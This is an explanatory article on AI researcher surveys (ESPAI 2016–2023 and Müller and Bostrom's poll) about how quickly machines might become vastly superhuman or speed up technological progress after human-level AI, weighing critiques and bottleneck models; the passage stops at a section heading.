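# What AI researchers expect to happen after machines reach human level: the survey evidence

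## What the surveys ask about the time after human-level AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its collaborators ask published AI researchers for forecasts about AI. Many of the questions are about when machines will be able to do everything people do, and do it better. A smaller number are about what happens next. Such machines might soon become far more capable than humans and speed up technology in general, or the decades after their arrival might look much like the decades before. The team asked researchers three questions about this in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with almost the same wording each time.

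### Arrival and aftermath

Researchers can agree on when machines will overtake people but disagree about what happens next, and a survey that asks only for the date would miss that disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of 1,714 researchers and found an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Boris, both expect this to happen around then. Ana thinks the machines will immediately start working on better machines, and that by 2049 science will be moving ten times faster than before. Boris thinks experiments and building factories will still take time, and that in 2077 the machines will be clearly but not vastly better than people.

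Ana and Boris would give a government quite different advice. If Ana is right, any rules and safety tests people want must be ready before the machines arrive, because two years is hardly enough time to draft and pass a law. If Boris is right, there is time to watch what happens and correct mistakes as they appear. A third researcher who disagrees with them about the date, and expects no such machines before 2150, could still share Ana's view of what would follow.

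A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on how far present methods are from human performance, while a forecast of what happens afterwards depends on how research responds once machines supply the labour. The questions about speed therefore begin by telling respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, so someone who thinks it is a century away does not have to lower their estimate of how fast things will change afterwards for that reason.

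### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

Ana's view goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for the general idea of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, traces the idea to Good's essay and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

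Good's reasoning makes a loop of machines designing better machines plausible, but it does not settle how fast the loop runs, which is the subject of most of the later dispute. Suppose, as a toy example, that the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., so on paper any number of generations fits into two years. Now suppose that the easy improvements go first and each redesign takes 50% longer than the one before. Ten generations then take about 113 years. Only the first case deserves to be called an explosion, and it requires the designers to get better faster than the problems get harder.

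The "takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A takeoff is fast if it lasts something like months or a few years and slow if it lasts decades, though there is no agreed line between the two. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long the transition takes, not how soon it begins. For example, two people could expect human-level AI in the same year but disagree about whether the takeoff will be fast or slow.

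### Where the clock starts

The surveys count time from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a demanding threshold that is met once unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

"Every task" includes surgery and house wiring as well as mathematics, so a single trade in which people still did better would delay HLMI. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that outperforms a surgeon but costs ten times the surgeon's wage. The definition ends with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI has arrived if engineers could build the machines, even if every hospital still employs people.

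Earlier surveys defined human-level AI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues tightened this definition, partly because they feared that people had read it as describing a rather modest level of performance, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

The strict definition affects all the answers about what happens after HLMI. AI research is itself a task, and it may not be the last one machines master. They might take over most of it years before they can also wire a house, so a feedback loop of the kind Good described could be well under way before HLMI arrives. A researcher who expects this might give a low probability of sudden change after HLMI because they think the change will already have happened. But HLMI is defined by feasibility, so the two years after it begin when the machines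 become possible, and some of that time would go on building them and putting them to work.

The surveys also ask some people about a similar milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In all three editions, the year with an even chance of FAOL was more than sixty years later than the year for HLMI, although one would expect the two to arrive at about the same time. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know why. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, some respondents count the time after HLMI from a weaker kind of machine than the definition describes. The questions about the aftermath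 refer only to HLMI, so this uncertainty applies to them too.

### Who answers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method. When Grace (2025) posted the FAQ at the end of October 2025, she still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the newest answers in the published papers are from October 2023.

The team chooses experts from the author lists of leading AI venues rather than by reputation, and emails them individually. In 2016 the venues were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the team used the same two conferences but invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author it could reach.

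| Edition | People contacted | Responses | Response rate | Answers on superhuman machines | Answers on technological speed-up | Answers on the explosion argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 213–214 | 225 | 232 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 371 | 339 | 386 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 281–282 | 297–298 | 299 |

A response rate of 15 percent is higher than the roughly 10 percent expected for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations, according to an analysis of 199 surveys cited by Grace and colleagues. The larger worry is that the people who reply differ from those who do not. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on the subject would have less reason to take part because of them. In 2023 the team also offered each participant $50, after a pilot in which payment raised the response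 rate substantially.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the base rate. The shortage of industry researchers may matter here because people inside AI companies can most closely observe AI systems doing AI research. Grace and colleagues compared such traits with opinions on the date of HLMI and its overall outcome, and found few significant associations. They do not report this comparison for the three questions about the aftermath.

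Only 7.6 percent of respondents said in 2023 that they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to dominate the sample, but most of the answers are quick judgments by people who know AI well and have not studied this particular problem. AI Impacts acknowledged this in its 2022 questionnaire, which asked only for "current best guesses".

The numbers in the last three columns of the table are much smaller than those in the column of responses because the survey software shows most questions to a random subset of participants, in order to cover many topics in about a quarter of an hour. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it, according to AI Impacts' FAQ. The evidence about the time after HLMI therefore comes from roughly 210 to 390 people per question in each edition, compared with the 1,714 who gave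 usable answers on the date of HLMI in 2023.

Because questions are assigned at random, the small groups should resemble the full set of respondents, but their results are less precise. With 300 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction. That margin covers only random sampling error and doesn't account for researchers who never replied.

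In 2023 each participant received at most one of the three questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so only about 880 people, just under a third of the total, answered any of them. If answers to two of the questions seem to conflict in that edition, they come from different groups of people, and nobody can check whether any individual held both views. In the earlier editions, more participants received more than one of the questions. AI Impacts could calculate correlations for 2016 among people who had received two of them, and in 2022 the three sets of answers add up to 1,096 from 738 respondents, so many people must have answered more than one. Some of the 2022 respondents had also taken earlier surveys, and the team gave them their old questions again, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

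### The three questions

In the *superhuman question*, respondents estimate the chance that there will be machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. In the *speed-up question*, they estimate the chance, for the same two periods, that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. In the *argument question*, they read a short argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and estimate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

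The superhuman question and the speed-up question cover different outcomes, and either outcome could occur without the other. Brilliant machines might have to wait years for laboratories and power stations, so that technology as a whole moved little faster, or machines only slightly better than people might speed everything up because millions of copies could work day and night. The argument question instead asks respondents to judge a piece of reasoning. They choose one of five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%), whereas they write in a percentage for the other two questions.

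Asking for a probability rather than a year may itself affect the results. When the surveys ask about the date of HLMI, half of the respondents name the year by which it would reach a given probability, and the other half give its probability by a given year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the fixed-year format has produced later dates every time. In 2023 it put the even chance of HLMI 34 years away, against 17 years for the other format. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate. The superhuman and speed-up questions use only fixed years. If the same effect applies to them, respondents would have described a faster takeoff if asked for a year instead.

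The usual summary for the questions with a blank is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Its advantage over an average is that a few answers of 0 or 100 barely move it, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. The median is 20 percent if a hundred researchers all answer 20, but also if 49 answer 0, two answer 20 and 49 answer 100.

The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the ranked answers, shows the difference between the two groups. It is the single value 20 in the unanimous group and runs from 0 to 100 in the divided group.

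## How soon machines would become vastly better than humans

In 2023 the median researcher saw a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance that they would be within thirty. These answers partly reflect doubt about a fast takeoff, but they may also reflect the demanding phrases "vastly better" and "at all professions". A researcher could give a low number because she expects machines to fall short of that standard in one profession, even if she expects nearly everything else to change at once.

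### What the question asks

The superhuman question is about the existence of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". According to a note in brackets, "vastly better" means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

The 10 percent estimate assumes that HLMI already exists, so it is not a forecast for any calendar year. For example, a researcher might give HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, and give machines a 10 percent chance of becoming vastly superhuman within two years of HLMI, whenever it arrives. She should then put the chance of vastly superhuman machines by 2049 at 5 percent or more, since 5 percent is half of 10 percent. Her full estimate would be higher, because HLMI might arrive well before 2047 and leave the machines more than two years to improve.

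The thirty-year probability includes the two-year probability, so someone who gave both median answers would leave a 40 percent chance that machines take more than thirty years to become vastly better than humans, or never do.

Respondents must decide for themselves how much better counts as "vastly", whereas the speed-up question gives a factor of ten as an example. They must also decide whether machines qualify if they are vastly more capable in some professions but only vastly cheaper in others. The natural reading is that they do, which makes the event easier to reach than if machines needed the same kind of advantage in every profession.

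The wording also changes from tasks to professions, which matters because of the unexplained gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL (69 years in 2023). Anyone who expects machines to take that long after HLMI to surpass people in every occupation should think it very unlikely that they will be vastly better at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Yet the median answer was 60 percent. Different people answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. But the group's answers are inconsistent, and some respondents probably had something other than the literal definitions in mind.

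### The answers and their spread

Each 2023 median is based on about 280 answers. In 2016, the two-year median was also 10 percent, but the thirty-year median was 50 percent.

Grace and colleagues published histograms of the 2023 answers for both horizons. In the captions, they describe the event as AI being vastly better than humans at "all tasks", although respondents had read "all professions". They also give the longer horizon as 20 years in the main text of the preprint, but it was 30 years in the questionnaire. For 2016, AI Impacts published a histogram of only the two-year answers.

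Grace and colleagues reported a numerical spread only for the two-year answers in 2016, when the interquartile range was 1 to 25 percent. About a quarter of respondents gave such a rapid change a chance of 1 percent or less, and about a quarter gave it at least 25 percent. A risk of 1 percent and a risk of 25 percent would justify very different amounts of preparation, but about three quarters of respondents agreed that the chance was no higher than 25 percent.

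The paper on the 2016 survey called explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable". That is a fair description of the two-year answers but not of the thirty-year answers, in which the median respondent thought vastly superhuman machines were as likely as not.

A median of 10 percent is also less exact than it looks, because people answer in round numbers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed another question from the 2023 survey in *AI Impacts Survey*, a post on his blog thezvi. He noted that hardly anyone answers 7 percent, so a small change in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. Opinions could also change somewhat while the median stays at 10.

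### The poll behind the question

The two time horizons go back at least to a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, while collecting material for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They asked four groups of people with an interest in AI about its future and reported the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

Müller and Bostrom also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but their machine only had to match a typical human, and only in most professions. They chose a behavioural definition and a newly coined term because they feared that familiar terms such as "singularity" would put some people off or associate the questionnaire with one camp. One expert replied that he could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps also have explained "most", which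 could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

Respondents then assumed that such a machine would exist at some point. They estimated the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They chose each probability from a menu in one-percentage-point steps.

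| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
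| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The combined thirty-year median of 75 percent is high largely because 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, who believe that the field should return to building general AI. The medians in the other three groups were between 50 and 60 percent. The most-cited authors are probably the group most like the researchers in the later surveys. Their medians were 5 percent for two years and 50 percent for thirty years, but only 29 of them replied.

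Müller and Bostrom also reported a mean of 19 percent for two years, almost double the median, so a minority must have given much higher answers than the rest. For thirty years the mean was 62 percent, below the median, because some people gave very low answers. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 35 points for thirty years. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many people answered near one end of the scale or the other.

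The people who replied to this poll may hold different views from those who did not. The invitation gave the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, and the conference participants knew the two organisers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part, telling them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, but three people are too few to show how non-respondents differed. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the predicted arrival dates, not the views on what would follow.

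*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-term technology forecasts, raises the same concern about polls of this kind, which Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI might soon lead to superintelligence. According to the critique, people who agree to answer questions about general AI almost certainly consider it a meaningful topic already, and believers in a coming technological "singularity" may have been overrepresented.

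The table gives this criticism some support, since the group most committed to general AI had the highest response rate and gave the highest answers. But this kind of selection would push the answers upward, so it cannot explain why the two-year answers are so low, with a median of only 15 percent even in that group.

### Why the two sets of numbers do not line up

The change from 10 and 75 percent in 2012–13 to 10 and 60 percent in 2023 doesn't show that researchers have become a little more cautious about the long run, because both the starting point and the finishing point were defined differently. Grace and colleagues tightened Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI for the later surveys.

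Müller and Bostrom's wording sets a lower bar for HLMI than the later surveys do. A machine that did bookkeeping, translation, legal drafting and most other jobs about as well as an ordinary worker, but could not wire a house, would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition. If ten years later it far outclassed the world's best bookkeepers, translators and lawyers but still could not wire a house, superintelligence would, by their wording, have arrived ten years after HLMI. Under the later surveys' wording, HLMI would still not have arrived, so the period they ask about would not have begun.

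In the later surveys, the period begins when machines already beat human workers at every task. This stricter starting point leaves less progress to make, which should raise the probabilities. But machines must also get far ahead of humans in all professions instead of most, which should lower them. The later surveys also let machines qualify by being vastly cheaper, an option that Müller and Bostrom did not offer. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the difference between 75 and 60 percent could reflect the wording, the people surveyed or a real change of opinion.

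### Does an answer of 10 percent make sense?

Mowshowitz thinks it is absurd to give machines only a 10 percent chance of being vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. In his words, "AI is vastly better than humans zero (0) years after HLMI." He argues that a machine works in a completely different way from a human brain, so if it can do everything better than a human can, it would be a strange coincidence if it were only slightly better at all of it. He suspects that the respondents did not think very hard, and imagined a world that goes on developing at its normal pace.

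The objection has some basis in the definition of HLMI. HLMI arrives only when machines overtake people at the last task. Because they will not overtake people at every task at once, they may by then have been pulling ahead at the others for decades. Chess programs, for example, are already far better than human players, though machines have not yet learned plumbing.

But the same definition also supports a reply to him. Here is an invented example of how four professions might look on the day HLMI arrives.

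| Profession | Quality of the machine's work | Machine's price as a share of the human price | Vastly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Slightly better than a human's | 0.1% | Yes, on price |
| Mathematician | Far beyond the best human's | 5% | Yes, on both |
| Surgeon | A small fraction of the human errors | 90% | Yes, on quality |
| Electrician | Slightly better than a human's | 95% | No |

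In this example, wiring was the last task at which machines surpassed people, and they are only just better than electricians. Mowshowitz is right about the other three professions. But a respondent who follows the wording has to say that machines have not become vastly better than people, because they are not vastly better at *all* professions, even though a visitor to this world would surely say that they had.

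The small lead over electricians is to be expected. Machines will surpass humans at some task last, and if they improve gradually, they will be only slightly better than humans at that task when HLMI arrives. The two-year question is then mostly about how quickly their lead grows in the profession where they are weakest.

The example also shows that the right answer depends on a few words in the question. If the question said "most professions", the condition would already be met on the day of HLMI, and the right answer would be 100 percent for both horizons. If it left out "or vastly cheaper", machines would still have to become vastly better than humans at translation, as well as at electrical work. So "at all professions" lowers the probability a respondent should give, while "or vastly cheaper" raises it. The second effect is probably strongest for desk work, where running another copy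 of a program costs very little, and weaker for jobs that need a robot.

Suppose that "vastly cheaper" means a tenth of the human price, and that the electrician's robot qualifies by getting cheaper. Its price would have to fall from 95 percent of the human price to 10 percent, which takes a little over three halvings. That means halving about every seven months to get there in two years, or about every nine years to get there in thirty.

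On these assumptions, someone who answers 10 percent for two years is saying that robot electricians probably won't halve in price every seven months. That opinion is sensible and compatible with very rapid change almost everywhere else.

The thirty-year answer is harder to defend in this way. A researcher who gives 60 percent leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one profession improves more slowly than a halving every nine years, even when machines can do all the research on robots better and more cheaply than people. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint, asking whether respondents really expect such machines to exist for generations without much happening.

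Some professions may have a ceiling, though. A haircut can only get so good, and the robot arms that give it can only get so cheap. Someone who believes this should give a low probability for thirty years, and even for three hundred, however fast she expects AI to improve at science or engineering. Her answer would mostly reflect her view of professions like hairdressing rather than her expectations about the takeoff.

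Mowshowitz could still be right, even about the last profession. HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper, so the final obstacle might be price alone. In the table's surgeon example, the machine may have been far more skilful than any human for years before its price fell below a surgeon's fee. If every late profession followed that pattern, machines would be vastly more capable than humans at all of them on the day HLMI arrived. Progress might also come in large jumps. If each new generation of robots were five times as productive as the one before, the first generation to overtake electricians might overtake them by a wide margin.

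An answer of 10 percent is coherent, but respondents may not have reached it by thinking about electricians. Müller and Bostrom's poll gives some reason to doubt that they did. Its respondents were asked about machines far ahead of humans in *most* professions, so one slow trade could not delay the result, yet the median for two years was still 10 percent. This may be partly because they started from machines that merely match typical workers and so have further to go. Still, the estimate was low even without the word "all", which fits Mowshowitz's suspicion that many people just find two years too short for anything so dramatic. A future survey could test this by asking half its respondents about all professions and half about most.

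## How soon technological progress would become about ten times faster

In 2023 the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Both estimates are higher than those for vastly superhuman machines. They are also harder to interpret, because there is no agreed way to measure how fast technology improves.

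### What respondents had to imagine

The question, as AI Impacts published it, is about "the rate of global technological improvement", so the event happens when progress becomes ten times faster, regardless of how much progress has accumulated by then. For example, if progress continued at its old speed for 23 months after HLMI and became ten times faster in the 24th, the event would have happened within two years, even though those two years brought only 33 months' worth of progress at the old speed.

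The word "global" excludes a speed-up in a single field. If AI research ran ten times faster while cars, medicines and power stations improved at their usual pace, a respondent should not count that as a global speed-up.

The factor of ten is only an example, so a respondent who considers a tripling dramatic could give a high probability without expecting anything close to a tenfold increase. In reporting the results, Grace and colleagues call the event "explosive progress", which is stronger than the wording respondents saw.

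The starting speed is unclear too. Suppose AI has already made progress four times faster by the day HLMI arrives. If a researcher measures the tenfold increase from the speed before AI, progress only has to become another two and a half times faster. If the researcher measures it from the speed on the day HLMI arrives, progress has to reach forty times the speed before AI.

### The answers and their spread

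Each 2023 median is based on just under 300 answers. The two-year answers had the same median in 2016, and Grace and colleagues reported an interquartile range of 5 to 50 percent for that year. About a quarter of respondents therefore put the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years at 5 percent or less, and about a quarter put it at 50 percent or more. The interquartile range is nearly twice as wide as the one for vastly superhuman machines (1 to 25 percent), perhaps because respondents interpreted "technological improvement" in different ways.

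A respondent who gave the median answer to both 2023 questions would see a 60 percent chance of the speed-up starting between two and thirty years after machines reach human level, and a 20 percent chance of it starting later or never.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a tenfold speed-up as "a century in a decade" in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, people would first land on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

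If politics also sped up tenfold, the Second World War would last about seven months. But people would not think any faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A tenfold speedup is easier to define in economic terms. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a long-run growth rate of 1.8 percent a year for total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. At ten times that rate, 18 percent a year, productivity would double about every four years instead of every 39.

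Whether progress has sped up tenfold depends on what one measures, though:

- **Patents** could increase tenfold within months of HLMI, because an application is a document and machines could write millions of them. If most described small variations on existing products, technology would hardly have moved.
- **Productivity growth** is closer to what most people care about, but it responds only when firms put inventions to use. A cure that is still in trials adds nothing to it.
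- **Capabilities in one field**, such as the efficiency of solar cells, are easier to check, but each field would give a different answer.

Fields differ mainly in how quickly researchers can test an idea. A computer can check a proof or run a new algorithm almost at once, whereas researchers have to test a drug in cells, animals and people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore suggests that formal and theoretical disciplines may speed up first, and that other sciences will follow only as they remove their "validation bottlenecks".

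A single global rate has to be an average over these fields, and the answer can depend on which average is used. Suppose technology consists of two equally important fields, and one becomes a hundred times faster while the other does not change. The ordinary average is a speed-up of about fifty times. But if every new product needs an advance from both fields, the slow one holds back the fast one, and the harmonic mean is more suitable. It gives a speed-up of just under two times.

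MacAskill and Moorhouse think there could be a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Jones, writing about productivity, warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. The survey's wording allows either reading, so fast fields might make up for slow ones or slow fields might limit overall progress. Jones's reading seems better for productivity, since advances in mathematics can't give a household the benefits of better medicine.

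### The case for an immediate speed-up

Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, asks whether machines that can do everything better than people would make technological progress about ten times faster, and answers, "I mean, yes, obviously?" He says one can doubt that HLMI will arrive, but that the consequences seem clear if it does. The only exception he considers is that people might have the wisdom and ability to mostly not use it.

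Since HLMI covers physical tasks too, the machines can run experiments, repair equipment and build new laboratories, so a shortage of scientists, technicians or builders no longer has to hold research back.

Jones's model shows how much it matters whether machines can do every research task or leave some to people. He treats research as a large number of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and combines them with an average in which the weakest tasks count most. For a typical field he uses the harmonic mean, based on earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields. He also assumes that machines and equipment make up a third of research spending at the start. If machines then become infinitely productive at their tasks, and people keep a share *p* of their present tasks, progress can speed up by a factor of at most (3/(2*p*))².

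| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | No limit |

In this model, machines must take over about half of human researchers' work before they can produce a tenfold speed-up, even if they are infinitely capable. HLMI meets that condition by definition, since machines can then do all of the work. This supports Mowshowitz's position, and it means we can infer little about the period after HLMI from forecasts of modest gains from AI that automates a small part of the economy.

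Assuming that machines already do half of research tasks, Jones calculates that automating the rest would only slightly more than double the speed of progress if machines became no more productive than they are now. For progress to become ten times faster, research machines would also have to become about four and a half times as productive on average. That average includes microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment that more intelligence may not improve much.

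MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. A tenfold speed-up takes much more than ten times the effort because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, and because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

In their conservative scenario, computing power for training AI stops growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They raise their estimate of the growth needed for a century of technological progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still consider that pace more likely than not. This is consistent with the survey medians, because ten years falls between the survey's two time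 horizons.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies a weakness in growth models of this kind, which assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Duplicated work adds nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. If a field has useful work for only a million researchers at once, it will progress no faster with a billion.

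### Steps that cannot be hurried

The argument for a delay is that research requires more than thinking. Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) lists experiments, data collection, expensive infrastructure such as a factory to test an idea at scale, and proving that something is safe. He argues that even incredibly powerful AI mainly removes only some of the bottlenecks in science.

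Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to research projects. Suppose a project takes ten years, including two that cannot be shortened because researchers must follow patients for that long after treatment. If machines do the other eight years' work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years, which is 3.6 times faster overall. If they do that work a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 years, which is 4.8 times faster. Even if they do it instantly, the two years remain, so the project can be at most five times faster, however intelligent the machines are.

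If a share *s* of the time is fixed and the work done in the rest becomes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). A tenfold speed-up requires the fixed share to be less than a tenth.

In biomedical research, even a small share of work that can't be sped up can substantially limit overall progress. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed published evidence in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* and concluded that current AI could speed up biomedical research about twofold. They think future systems could do physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster.

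Suppose a project now spends 45 percent of its time on each kind of task and the remaining 10 percent waiting for permits and for cells to grow. If both kinds of task reached those maximum speed-ups, the whole project would be only about eight times faster. If the waiting were also eliminated, it would be forty times faster.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments but thought large gains in writing and publishing papers were plausible. The sample is small, and the study deliberately leaves out the possibility of replacing biological experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse give that possibility considerable weight, and they also expect machines to put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments, so that fewer are needed.

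Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but the survey question is about the worldwide rate of progress, which also depends on how many projects finish each year. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions the corresponding idea in computing, Gustafson's law, which is about using extra capacity to solve a bigger problem rather than the same one sooner. If machines ran ten times as many trials at once, ten times as many results would arrive each year, even if each trial still took two years.

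Jones's limits are looser than Amdahl's for a similar reason. If 20 percent of research spending goes on tasks that machines cannot improve, his formula allows a speed-up of up to 25 times instead of five, because the money saved on everything else can pay for five times as much work on the slow tasks. The extra spending helps if the problem is a shortage of laboratories, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

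Running projects in parallel could also explain why the two survey answers are so far apart. If machines began ten times as many two-year projects on the day of HLMI, the first results would arrive just as the two years ended. Thirty years would leave time for fifteen successive rounds. A researcher who reasons this way could reasonably answer 20 percent for two years and 80 percent for thirty, at least if she counts only technologies that have passed their tests. If she also counts new designs and theorems, 20 percent looks too low.

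### From possible machines to a changed world

The two-year window may be shorter than it sounds because it starts when HLMI becomes feasible, which could be before anyone has built it. In the survey's questions about individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. If respondents understood HLMI the same way, building the first machine could take up to half of the two years, and its owners would still need large numbers of chips and robots.

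People would then have to start using the machines. Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, all of whom named the scientific community's adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck. In one protein-engineering project in the study, AI-guided testing took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. Most of the possible gain depended on logistics, since the project's scientists thought better planning could cut the time to two months and continuous operation could cut it to a week or two.

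HLMI should shorten such delays, since machines that do every task better than people can also plan and deliver, but it would not necessarily shorten the wait for official approval. The definition of HLMI excludes work in which being human is itself an advantage, so a law requiring a human official to approve each new drug could remain in force after machines had surpassed people at everything else. Governments could also bar the machines from some kinds of research, a narrower version of the exception Mowshowitz allows.

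A low answer to the speed-up question may be a forecast about politics. One researcher might answer 5 percent because she thinks experiments take too long, and another because he expects governments to restrict the machines. Only the second would expect faster progress if governments chose to allow it.

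## Whether researchers accept the argument for an intelligence explosion

In 2023 the median researcher gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Of those who answered, 47 percent rated its chances lower than that and 29 percent rated them higher.

Respondents to the argument question judge the reasoning rather than make a forecast, so they could accept it without expecting any of the events it describes, or reject it and still expect very fast progress.

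### The argument step by step

Respondents read two sentences, which AI Impacts attributed to "some people". The reasoning in them has three parts:

1. The premise is that AI systems do nearly all research and development.
2. The mechanism is a feedback loop, in which improvements in AI speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
3. The conclusion is that in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

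The premise covers all kinds of research and development, so it would be false if AI did all the work at AI companies but people still ran most drug trials and tested most aircraft engines.

A researcher who thinks AI will never do nearly all research can still accept the argument, because the premise is only a supposition. But some respondents may have given a low answer because they found the premise far-fetched. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents to assume HLMI only for the superhuman and speed-up questions. In the question about the argument, only the word "if" marks the premise as a supposition.

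Doubts of this kind are probably common. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an existing occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. Jobs in computing and mathematics came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences, with 77, and then by healthcare, management and the arts. Many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be among the last that machines take over.

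The mechanism is easier to accept than the conclusion, since it requires only that better AI speeds up research and so brings the next improvement in AI sooner. If this feedback loop made technology advance 10 percent faster each year than the year before, progress after five years would be only about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. For progress to become ten times faster in five years, its speed would have to rise by about 58 percent a year. A researcher can therefore believe in the feedback loop and still think the conclusion is badly wrong.

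### What "could" and "broadly correct" leave open

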